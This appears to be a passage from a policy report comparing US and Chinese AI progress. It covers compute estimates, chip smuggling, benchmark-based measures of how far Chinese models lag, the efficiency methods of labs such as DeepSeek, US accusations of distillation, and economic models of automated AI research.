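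China's own chip production is also uncertain. American officials thought Huawei could make at most about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. For 2026, the Hudson Institute cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that put Huawei's expected output at the processing capacity of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, against 6.89 million for the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* tests a much more generous assumption: 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, and two million in 2026. Huawei would still produce only about 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025 and 4% in 2026. The dispute over Huawei's output therefore matters a lot to Chinese labs but barely changes the ratio between the two countries.

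Smuggling could change it more. Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry, say that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Their public evidence is that China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. Much of this gap arises because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it went first, so a server that travels through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary, unrestricted servers, but the machines arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for an ordinary server. Nanos and colleagues put the trade visible in public statistics at $11 billion or more in 2026. This is good evidence that many AI servers reached China, but weaker evidence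 of how many chips they contained.

If each smuggled chip draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, and has a third of a B300's capacity, 1.5 gigawatts would power the equivalent of roughly 250,000 B300s. That is more than the highest of the estimates for Huawei's output in 2026.

Counting export licences can instead lead governments to overestimate a rival's compute. In January 2026 the United States began to allow limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. According to eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China*, about ten Chinese companies had approval to buy it, but Nvidia had delivered none because Chinese officials discouraged the purchases.

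The difference between a sevenfold and a thirteenfold US lead in compute equals about seven months of algorithmic progress if efficiency rises 3-fold a year, or about three months if it rises 10-fold. Chinese models lag American ones by a comparable amount of time.

National totals also don't show how much compute any one developer can use. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives Google about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. These shares are out of date, but the reasoning still applies. In the project's scenario, China holds 15% of the world's compute and gathers 10% of the world's compute into a single national effort, which would put that effort at or above OpenAI's level. China would need no extra chips to do this, so a foreign government that tracked only shipments would miss the change.

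### How test scores become months

Once a rival releases a model, anyone can test it. Analysts usually convert the results into a *lag*, which can mean two things. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current capabilities. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current capabilities, so estimating it requires a forecast.

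The same countries can look almost equal on one test and far apart on another. In April 2026 The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had fallen to 2.7%. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview 1,464.

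A percentage gap between Arena ratings means very little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Subtracting 1,000 from every rating would make the gap 8.4% without changing the models. Only the 39-point difference matters. On a scale where 400 points mean tenfold odds of winning, it implies that voters would prefer Claude about 56% of the time. That preference is real but modest, and it does not measure how long ByteDance would need to catch up. In the same month, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, evaluated China's DeepSeek V4 Pro on a suite of benchmarks and judged it about eight months behind the frontier.

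The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) avoids some of these problems. It treats benchmarks the way examiners treat exam questions of varying difficulty, and assumes that a model's score depends on one underlying capability:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A benchmark's difficulty is the capability a model needs to score 50%. Its slope describes how sharply scores rise around that point. A statistical program estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores, so models can be compared even if they were scored on different benchmarks.

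If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, and one with 155 should score 73%. But going from 165 to 170 raises the score only from 95% to 98%. The same gap in capability can therefore appear as 23 percentage points on a hard test and 3 on an easier one. The ECI's main weakness is that it assumes a single capability, when a model can be excellent at programming and mediocre at mathematics.

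### The case of Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model, on 16 July 2026. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a web page.

Moonshot published results for K3 on 35 benchmarks. K3 outperformed Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, noted that 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, that none tested cyber skills, biology or very long documents, and that none seriously tested mathematics.

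The analyst then measured the lag in several ways. On an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, K3 ranked third in the world and was about 1.5 months behind. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of that index, so it probably measures everyday usefulness better than general capability.

Epoch had not yet published an ECI for K3, so scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 from the first available results. This put K3 between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex from 5 February and GPT-5.4 Pro from 5 March, and therefore 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The score's 90% interval was 153.9 to 158.2. On Epoch AI's scores for American models, the bottom of that interval corresponds to GPT-5.2 Pro from December 2025 and the top to GPT-5.5 from April 2026, so the interval implies a lag of three to seven months.

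The forward-looking lag was measured against Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched on 7 April with an estimated ECI of 161. If Moonshot kept improving at its past rate, it would reach that score in late December, 8.6 months after Mythos Preview's launch. The same calculation gave 8.8 months for Z.ai and 11 months for the trend of the best Chinese models as a group.

The lag also varied by subject. K3 matched Fable 5 at writing GPU kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently. But it was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

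Kimi K3's cyber results were worse. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it with CAISI, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a benchmark on which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a complete attack. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. Yet The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that these results fit AISI's earlier estimate that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber. A wide gap in scores can mean a short lag if the leading models have just improved sharply, and AISI had seen some of its largest ever jumps that spring.

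Moonshot released its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matched Anthropic's June model on three new *cyber ranges*, simulated networks for practising attacks. This puts it about four months behind on those tests. But EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on the Artificial Analysis index. K3 had looked only six weeks behind on that index in July, so a government that relied on the July estimate would have been wrong by December.

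### The longer record

The average gap between models is a better basis for policy than a single release. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The best open-weight models, most of them now Chinese, trailed closed ones by an average of four months from January 2026, in data that predates K3.

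CAISI's evaluations fall in the same range. In November 2025 CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model yet but behind the American leaders. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates that June model as similar to December's GPT-5.2 overall and to February's Opus 4.6 in cyber.

| Measurement | Chinese or open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | 1.5 months |
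| scaling01, preliminary ECI | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Epoch AI, ECI | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| CAISI, overall | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, cyber, July 2026 | Open-weight models | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01, forward-looking | Moonshot's trend | 8.6 months |

Apart from the Artificial Analysis figure, these measurements fairly consistently put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind in 2026. In November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that they might fall nine months behind.

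A lag can shrink in months while the gap in capability stays the same. By scaling01's estimates, OpenAI's models were gaining 14.3 ECI points a year and Anthropic's 25. A seven-month lag at OpenAI's pace and a four-month lag at Anthropic's both equal about 8 points. Epoch's average gap for open-weight models in 2026 was also 8 points, so some of the apparent catching up may only mean that the frontier was moving faster.

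### What the tests miss

All of these comparisons use released models, but labs have their best models for some time before the public does. The true lead depends on both sides' delays:

private lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

If the leader holds a model for four months before release and the follower for one, a five-month lag between their public releases means the follower finished its model eight months later. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They also estimate that Anthropic held Mythos for about 114 days before the public got Fable 5, a related model. American labs probably spend longer on safety tests than Chinese ones, so the public lag is more likely to understate the American lead than to overstate it. But nobody outside the Chinese labs knows how long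 they hold their models.

Methods are harder to observe than models. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can see its size and design, but not its training data or the experiments that failed. Even so, outsiders know more about how Chinese labs train their models than about how American labs do. Epoch AI's database lists fairly confident estimates of training compute for many Chinese models, whereas most entries for the leading American models are blank or speculative. This may change. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects China's most powerful models to stop being freely downloadable. Foreign governments could then still test the models through a paid service, but not inspect their weights.

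Rivals eventually work out each other's methods. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one lab sells a product based on a new advance and others reverse-engineer it. By their measure, an open-weight model matched OpenAI's first reasoning model after 8.5 months. A government would learn of a decisive new algorithm by noticing a product that its own country's labs could not yet match. If a rival lab used the algorithm only internally, the government might learn of it much later.

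Developers can also tune a model to a public benchmark by training it on tasks that closely resemble the test. Governments can reduce this problem by keeping some test questions secret. K3 beat Fable 5 on a composite score that Cloutier and colleagues designed, yet the firm's staff preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because of the software around it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) adds that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect, and that much of their use in the American economy is hard to track. Capability scores therefore reveal little about who is ahead in adoption.

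### The temptation to trust the count

Governments can estimate a rival's compute to within perhaps a factor of two. For the rival's algorithms, they have only anecdotes or a range so wide that it hardly constrains anything. Officials can easily give compute more weight because it is better measured. Export bans can reinforce this bias, since officials can report how many chips a ban kept out of China, but nobody can count the ideas it prompted Chinese engineers to have.

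This mistake could matter a lot, because compute alone can be a bad guide to how capable an individual model is. Epoch estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, and that Moonshot used 4.2 × 10²⁴ to train Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out four months later. Grok 4 took more than a hundred times as much compute but scored less than two points higher on the ECI. The Grok figure is speculative, and the Kimi figure leaves out the compute used to train any stronger models that Kimi learned from. Still, a planner who had only the compute figures would have expected a much bigger difference in scores.

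Measuring more things still leaves a bias toward what can be observed. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* compares the two sides' strength in everything from raw materials and energy to telecoms networks and consumer devices. This corrects too narrow a focus on the most advanced chips, but it would still leave out a secret training method.

Governments can overreact to visible algorithms too. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes American policy swinging from extreme confidence to self-doubt within one week of January 2025. On the 13th the Commerce Department published a plan to control the worldwide spread of AI chips, and on the 20th DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. China's real abilities can have changed little in those seven days. Chinese labs also publish more of their methods than American labs do, so observers may conclude that Chinese labs have more methods.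 The bias towards what is visible therefore inflates estimates of both American chips and Chinese algorithms.

Officials may be able to count compute, and it may also decide who leads, but these are separate questions. CSIS notes that OpenAI needed about 25,000 chips to train GPT-4 and that a frontier model could need millions by 2030. If so, a country without that many chips might be unable to compete, however good its methods. Compute may also attract researchers, the input that is hardest to count. Wang writes that Chinese researchers move to the United States partly because they can use far more compute there. Every frontier model since 2023 has come from the country with more chips, but that country also had more money and a head start, and two countries are too few to separate these causes.

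Chan accepts that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if AI leadership depended only on compute and a race to human-level AI. But even in that race, chip ownership alone does not explain the record. AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag in cyber capabilities fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026, although China's share of the world's AI chips had been falling. Chinese labs may have had compute that the count missed, found better methods, or copied more from American models. More smuggling would be a reason for stricter enforcement, but better methods would be a reason to doubt that enforcement is enough.

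A government could test its estimate of Chinese compute by using it to make predictions. Before each major Chinese release, its analysts could write down the lag they expect, then compare it with the lag measured on secret tests. If the models kept turning out better than predicted, the analysts would know they were missing something, but they would still have to find out whether it was uncounted chips or better algorithms.

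## How labs with less compute have kept close

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023. Unless Chinese labs have far more chips than anyone has counted, they must be getting more out of each chip or saving compute by using American labs' work. DeepSeek is the best lab to start with because it has published a lot about how it trains its models.

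### DeepSeek V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and reported that it performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of the time. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion for each token. Such models train slowly if too much text goes to a few of the experts, because the chips holding those experts become a bottleneck. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, which can make the model worse. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a gentler method that, after each training step, makes overloaded experts slightly less likely to receive text and underused ones slightly more likely.

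V3 also saves memory. An ordinary Transformer stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token so that it can look back at them. In a long text, these lists can fill a chip's memory. DeepSeek's *multi-head latent attention* (MLA) stores one much shorter list per token and reconstructs the keys and values from it.

DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for much of the training arithmetic. These take half the memory of the usual 16-bit numbers, and chips can process them faster. It was the first lab to report that this worked for such a large model. Its engineers also had to work with the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 sold in China with slower connections between chips. They scheduled the work so that chips kept calculating while data travelled between them.

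DeepSeek's V3 became famous for costing $5.6 million, a figure DeepSeek calculated by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Nearly all those hours went to pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took 2,048 chips less than two months. The figure is credible, since *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies ordinary scaling formulas to V3's size and predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours. V3 therefore cost about what a model of its design should cost, though the formulas can't show whether it is unusually good for the price.

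DeepSeek said that the $5.6 million it published as V3's training cost leaves out earlier research and experiments. If the final run took about 10% of research and development compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, the total would be about $56 million. If it took 23%, as at MiniMax, the total would be about $24 million. Post-training accounts for only $10,000 of the published figure, partly because V3 learned some of its reasoning from a model in DeepSeek's R1 series. The figure does not include the cost of training that model.

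R1 came out in January 2025, four months after OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. DeepSeek built R1 from V3 with *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Standard versions need a second large model to estimate how good each attempt is. DeepSeek's version, GRPO, has the model write several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average, so it needs no second model.

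Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations and speculates that training o1 took 4 × 10²⁵, assuming that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o and that post-training added little compute. If these figures are right, R1 came close to o1 on some benchmarks with a tenth of the training compute.

### DeepSeek V4, Kimi and GLM

DeepSeek has continued to reduce how much its models must store and look back through. MLA shortened the record of each token, and V4, released in 2026, also merges the records of several tokens into one (*Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference*, 2026). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also describes training with 4-bit numbers and Muon, a newer optimizer. CAISI still judged V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that compresses memory further and presents it as a starting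 point for more scaling, so DeepSeek evidently does not regard efficiency as a replacement for compute.

Other Chinese labs soon adopted DeepSeek's methods. In an article about a tour of 14 Chinese labs, Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic of the newsletter Exponential View report that multi-head latent attention (MLA) first appeared in DeepSeek's V2 in May 2024 and cut the memory needed for attention by more than 93% (published in Chinese by Huxiu as *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本*, 2026). Moonshot later used MLA in Kimi K2, Z.ai in GLM-5 and Ant Group in Ling-2.5.

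These labs also do substantial training of their own. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, describes what two of them did after pre-training. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with reinforcement learning on text and images together, across coding, reasoning and agent tasks. Z.ai put GLM-5 through three rounds of reinforcement learning, first on reasoning, then on agent tasks and finally on general ones.

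### Whether a shortage of chips produces better ideas

In an Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho considers three ways a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up: inventing better methods faster, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each can close the gap only if it helps that lab more than it helps the leaders.

Scarcity plausibly helps invention. A lab short of chips has to look for large savings, and it loses less when a training run fails than a lab training at a much larger scale does. MLA and GRPO suggest that DeepSeek's researchers choose good problems. But labs need compute to find out whether an idea works, and improvements whose benefits grow with scale are worth more to the lab with more chips.

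The richer labs can also pay more for researchers. Ho puts junior salaries at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for the cost of living, the American companies pay about twice as much. Google and OpenAI, which both have a lot of compute, developed the modern language model, scaling laws and reasoning models. Ho concludes that labs with more compute probably have an advantage in inventing new methods.

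That seems right for the largest advances, though the evidence partly reflects who had a head start. Most leading Chinese labs are only a few years old, so they could hardly have invented the Transformer in 2017.

### Copying methods

A lab that copies the leader can skip the leader's failed experiments, and it also knows that the result is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, with little public information to work from. Several labs built reasoning models within months of o1's release.

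Methods spread fastest when developers publish them. Lambert, quoted in Willison (2025), observed that some Chinese companies started building their own large models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many needed just six months to get near the best open-weight models. This is strong evidence that a new lab can catch up quickly using published methods, but weaker evidence of how fast a lab can reconstruct methods that American companies keep secret.

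Copying can only do so much to close the gap. A lab that learned every detail of a rival's model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. The rival can also copy in return. American labs can read DeepSeek's papers and inspect its models, while Chinese labs have to infer much of what American labs do from their finished products. A Chinese lab that publishes a new method may therefore teach its richer rivals more than it learns from them.

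Within China, though, openness may make the labs stronger as a group. Azhar and Petrovic describe a cycle in which each lab tests the others' published methods and adopts those that work, and some labs accept a change only if it improves efficiency by at least 20%. ByteDance, which has far more money and compute than most of its Chinese rivals, is the main exception to this openness.

### What distillation can save

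Distillation favours the lab that is behind, because the method requires a stronger model to learn from. Ho calls distillation the most convincing of the three explanations. The clearest evidence comes from DeepSeek, which trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on R1's answers.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME (maths competition) | MATH | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
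| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

How much compute distillation saves depends on the test. On MATH, the 7-billion-parameter model is almost as good as R1. On GPQA, where guessing among four answers would give 25%, the smallest model does poorly. Ho estimates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given MATH score by several orders of magnitude, but only several-fold for a given GPQA score. A company that advertised its MATH results could therefore make a distilled model look much closer to its teacher than it is.

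Broader evidence also points to a several-fold saving from distillation. Olmo 3, an American open-weight model, outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models are worse at recalling facts.

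A lab does not need much data to distil another lab's model. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Even 100 billion tokens is under 1% of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. Azhar and Petrovic's figures imply an output price of roughly $24 per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6. At that price, 100 billion tokens would cost $2.4 million, and 4 billion would cost less than $100,000.

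However, distillation cannot replace a lab's own training. To reason well across many kinds of task, a model usually has to learn from its own trial and error, which is why Kimi and GLM go through so much reinforcement learning. Leading labs can also choose not to release their best models to the public, so that followers cannot distill from them. Ho tentatively concludes that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but does not close it.

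### The American accusations and China's denial

In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, a White House official, warned that foreign companies were using distillation to release models that appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

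On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) went much further in a joint advisory, which named six companies and described distillation as "the core, not merely a supplement" of how they develop AI. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) summarises the charges against each company.

| Company | What the agencies say it did |
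|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Ran organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok from late 2024 |
| Moonshot AI | Starting in mid-2025, built its Kimi models with the help of millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT |
| Alibaba | Used outputs from Claude and GPT-5 to improve Qwen in late 2025 |
| MiniMax | Extracted written-out reasoning and data for reinforcement learning |
| StepFun | Took reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 |
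| Z.ai | Extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The agencies said the companies used fraudulent accounts and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China's foreign ministry rejected the accusations the next day. According to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" and urged the United States not to make unfounded claims. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

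The volume and detail of the accusations make it likely that at least some of these companies trained on American models' outputs. It is harder to establish whether distillation was the core of their work, because a token count doesn't measure how much those tokens improved a model. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* points out that most labs distil, including from each other, and that China produces over 40% of the world's AI papers and about half of its AI researchers. These figures show that Chinese labs have the people to invent methods, but not where any particular model got its abilities.

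The advisory also says that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure excludes the cost of distilled data. At the prices above, buying that data would have added fairly little. The figure also leaves out the much larger amount that American companies spent on the models that produced the data. If DeepSeek's campaigns began in late 2024, they came too late to contribute much to V3's pre-training, which accounts for most of the $5.6 million. They could have contributed more to V3's post-training and to later models.

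### How much of the efficiency is real

Chinese labs have clearly made models cheaper to run. Outsiders can check these savings by downloading an open-weight model and measuring how much memory it uses. Azhar and Petrovic report that V4-Flash, the smaller version of V4, needs 10% as much memory as the previous generation. V4 Pro rivals Claude Opus 4.6 in some respects, but Opus costs 11 times as much per input token and 28 times as much per output token. Prices also depend on profit margins, but Z.ai claims a gross margin of 50% while charging far less than Anthropic, which suggests that its low prices are not simply a subsidy.

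Chip analyst Brendan Burke says that Chinese labs cut the complexity of attention calculations by an order of magnitude because they had too few chips to do otherwise (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). Larridin, a company that measures how businesses use AI, finds that Chinese models handle about 75% of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the cost of American ones. American models are still better at the hardest tasks. Savings like these partly make up for a shortage of chips if a country wants to run as many copies of a good model as possible.

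Training efficiency is harder to judge. Li (2026) writes in *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* that leading Chinese models may cost about a tenth as much to train. Azhar and Petrovic estimate that Chinese labs get 4 to 7 times as much capability from each unit of compute as scaling laws predict. They start from an American lead in available AI compute that grew from threefold in 2023 to nearly eightfold by early 2026. They assume that about half of China's compute goes to serving users, which leaves Chinese labs with roughly as much for training as American labs had in mid-2023. On that basis, Chinese models should have been at least two years behind, but they were only six to eight months behind, a difference Azhar and Petrovic attribute to efficiency.

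This estimate's weakness is that it assumes training efficiency is roughly constant over time. Chinese labs in late 2025 should have done far better than American labs did with the same compute in mid-2023, because everyone's methods had improved. If efficiency triples each year, two years of ordinary progress would make any lab 9 times as efficient, which is more than the whole estimated advantage. The estimate is therefore good evidence that Chinese labs kept up as methods improved, but weak evidence that they use compute better than American labs do today.

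The assumption about how much compute goes to serving users is also uncertain. Azhar and Petrovic put Chinese usage at about 300 trillion tokens a day in February 2026, while the official figure for March was just over 140 trillion. If the official figure is more accurate, Chinese labs may have had more compute left for training and needed less of an efficiency advantage to keep close. But many companies share China's compute, so a typical lab there may be further behind its American rivals in compute than the national ratio suggests.

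Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that neither DeepSeek nor Kimi K2 is strong evidence of a Chinese advantage in efficiency, because most advances in one country quickly reach the other. On this view, DeepSeek may have excellent engineers, but their inventions do not stay exclusive for long.

### Whether seven months can cover a tenfold gap

Some arithmetic shows how much these explanations have to account for. Suppose a follower reaches the leader's old level only by waiting until better methods reduce the compute it takes. The gap in training compute that it can cover is then

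gap = (annual gain in efficiency)^(lag in months / 12)

Efficiency would have to grow about 52-fold a year (10^(12/7)) to close a tenfold gap in seven months. Growth of 3-fold a year would close only a 1.9-fold gap in that time, and growth of 10-fold a year would close a 3.8-fold gap. Scher's weighted average of nearly 60-fold a year would be enough, but it measures how fast developers catch up, so it already includes the effects of copying and distillation.

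DeepSeek V3 may be a real example of such a gap. It came out seven months after GPT-4o and, by DeepSeek's account, performed about as well. If Epoch AI's guess about o1 is right, GPT-4o took roughly ten times as much compute to train as V3.

Labs with less compute may have kept close partly because they can skip some experiments, so their training runs differ less in size from the leader's than their total compute budgets do. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's research and development compute but puts 23% of it into final runs, as MiniMax did, while the leader puts in 10%, the follower's final runs use nearly a quarter as much compute as the leader's.

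| | Methods improve 3-fold a year | Methods improve 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in research and development compute | 10-fold | 10-fold |
| Gap in final training runs | 4.3-fold | 4.3-fold |
| Gap left after seven months of better methods | 2.3-fold | 1.1-fold |

Distillation could plausibly supply the remaining 2.3-fold, and at the faster rate almost no gap remains. If the follower used only 12% of its compute for final runs, as Z.ai did, the remaining gap would be 4.4-fold at the slower rate and 2.2-fold at the faster one. Distillation might still cover either gap, although 4.4-fold is near the top of what the evidence supports.

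This calculation already assumes a good deal of copying, because the follower's methods have to be as good as the leader's were seven months earlier and then improve at the same pace. The follower could gain more by copying the best methods of several labs and combining them. Chinese labs may also have better methods of their own, or more chips than outsiders think. The arithmetic can't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that a seven-month lag is possible even if Chinese researchers are no more inventive than American ones.

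### From following to overtaking

The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, overstated the case when he said on the day of the advisory that because Chinese companies distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us". A lab that catches up cheaply has more money left for its own research. It can also learn from several American models with different strengths, then improve on all of them with its own reinforcement learning. Ho agrees that catching up makes it easier to overtake later, but notes that a lab would take the lead only by inventing faster than the leaders.

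DeepSeek's attention designs are real inventions, and rivals have adopted them. But they mainly let a lab use less compute to do what others could already do, and DeepSeek published them, so labs with more chips can use them too. A better sign that Chinese labs were overtaking American ones would be a Chinese model with an important new ability that American labs needed months to reproduce, as Chinese labs did with OpenAI's o1.

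No Chinese lab has so far made a major advance like those Ho cites from Google and OpenAI. But Ho cites only a handful over about seven years, so a few years without one from China is weak evidence of where the next will come from.

The importance of distillation should become easier to measure. Lambert lists Anthropic's "Distillation defenses", from 12 October 2026, and OpenAI's "Combatting adversarial distillation", from 20 November. If these defences work and the Chinese lag grows while the compute gap stays the same, distillation was a large part of how Chinese labs kept close. If the lag hardly changes, their own methods mattered more. Export controls may complicate the comparison, since Ahmed names them alongside the crackdown on distillation as reasons why Chinese models could fall further behind.

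## Models of what a compute lead buys once AI does research

Invention in AI has so far depended on human researchers, and a state cannot get more of them by buying chips. That would change with automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI. Each running copy of a sufficiently capable model would be a researcher, so a country's chips would determine how many researchers it has as well as how many experiments they can run. An algorithm that let the model run on less compute would also add researchers without adding chips, so betting on compute and betting on algorithms would become partly the same strategy.

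### How far researchers can replace experiments

Economists describe research with a *production function*, an equation that relates inputs to output. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) use two inputs, compute for experiments and the labour of human or AI researchers. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one can replace the other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute and a lab responds by using 2% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2.

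At an elasticity of zero, adding researchers without adding experiments produces no extra progress, just as extra drivers are no use without extra trucks. At an infinite elasticity, enough thinking can replace any experiment. The true value could lie anywhere in between. More researchers can design experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones, but eventually they have to test their ideas.

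If both inputs matter equally at the start, the equation is:

research effort = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (elasticity − 1) / elasticity

The table shows how much research effort grows when a lab adds researchers but no compute for experiments.

| Elasticity | 10 times the researchers | 100 times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1-fold (no gain) | 1-fold | 1-fold |
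| 0.61 | 2.1-fold | 2.7-fold | 3-fold |
| 0.83 | 2.8-fold | 6-fold | 32-fold |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 10-fold | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6-fold | 35-fold | no limit |
| Infinite | 5.5-fold | 51-fold | no limit |

If the elasticity is below 1, a shortage of experiments caps research progress, no matter how many researchers a lab has or how clever they are. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2025) illustrates this cap with an elasticity equivalent to 0.83.

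A country with ten times the chips can have ten times as many AI researchers and run ten times as many experiments, which gives it ten times the research effort at any elasticity. The elasticity matters more for the country that is short of chips. Suppose it has a tenth of the leader's compute, but its models need so little compute to run that it has just as many AI researchers. At an elasticity of zero, it does 10% as much research as the leader, so its efficient models don't help. At 0.83 it does 28% as much, and at 2.58 it does 46%. A low elasticity therefore strengthens the case for betting on compute, because better algorithms make up for less of a chip shortage.

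### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the labs used far more of it per employee. The size of that response implies an elasticity of 2.58, which means labs can easily substitute one for the other.

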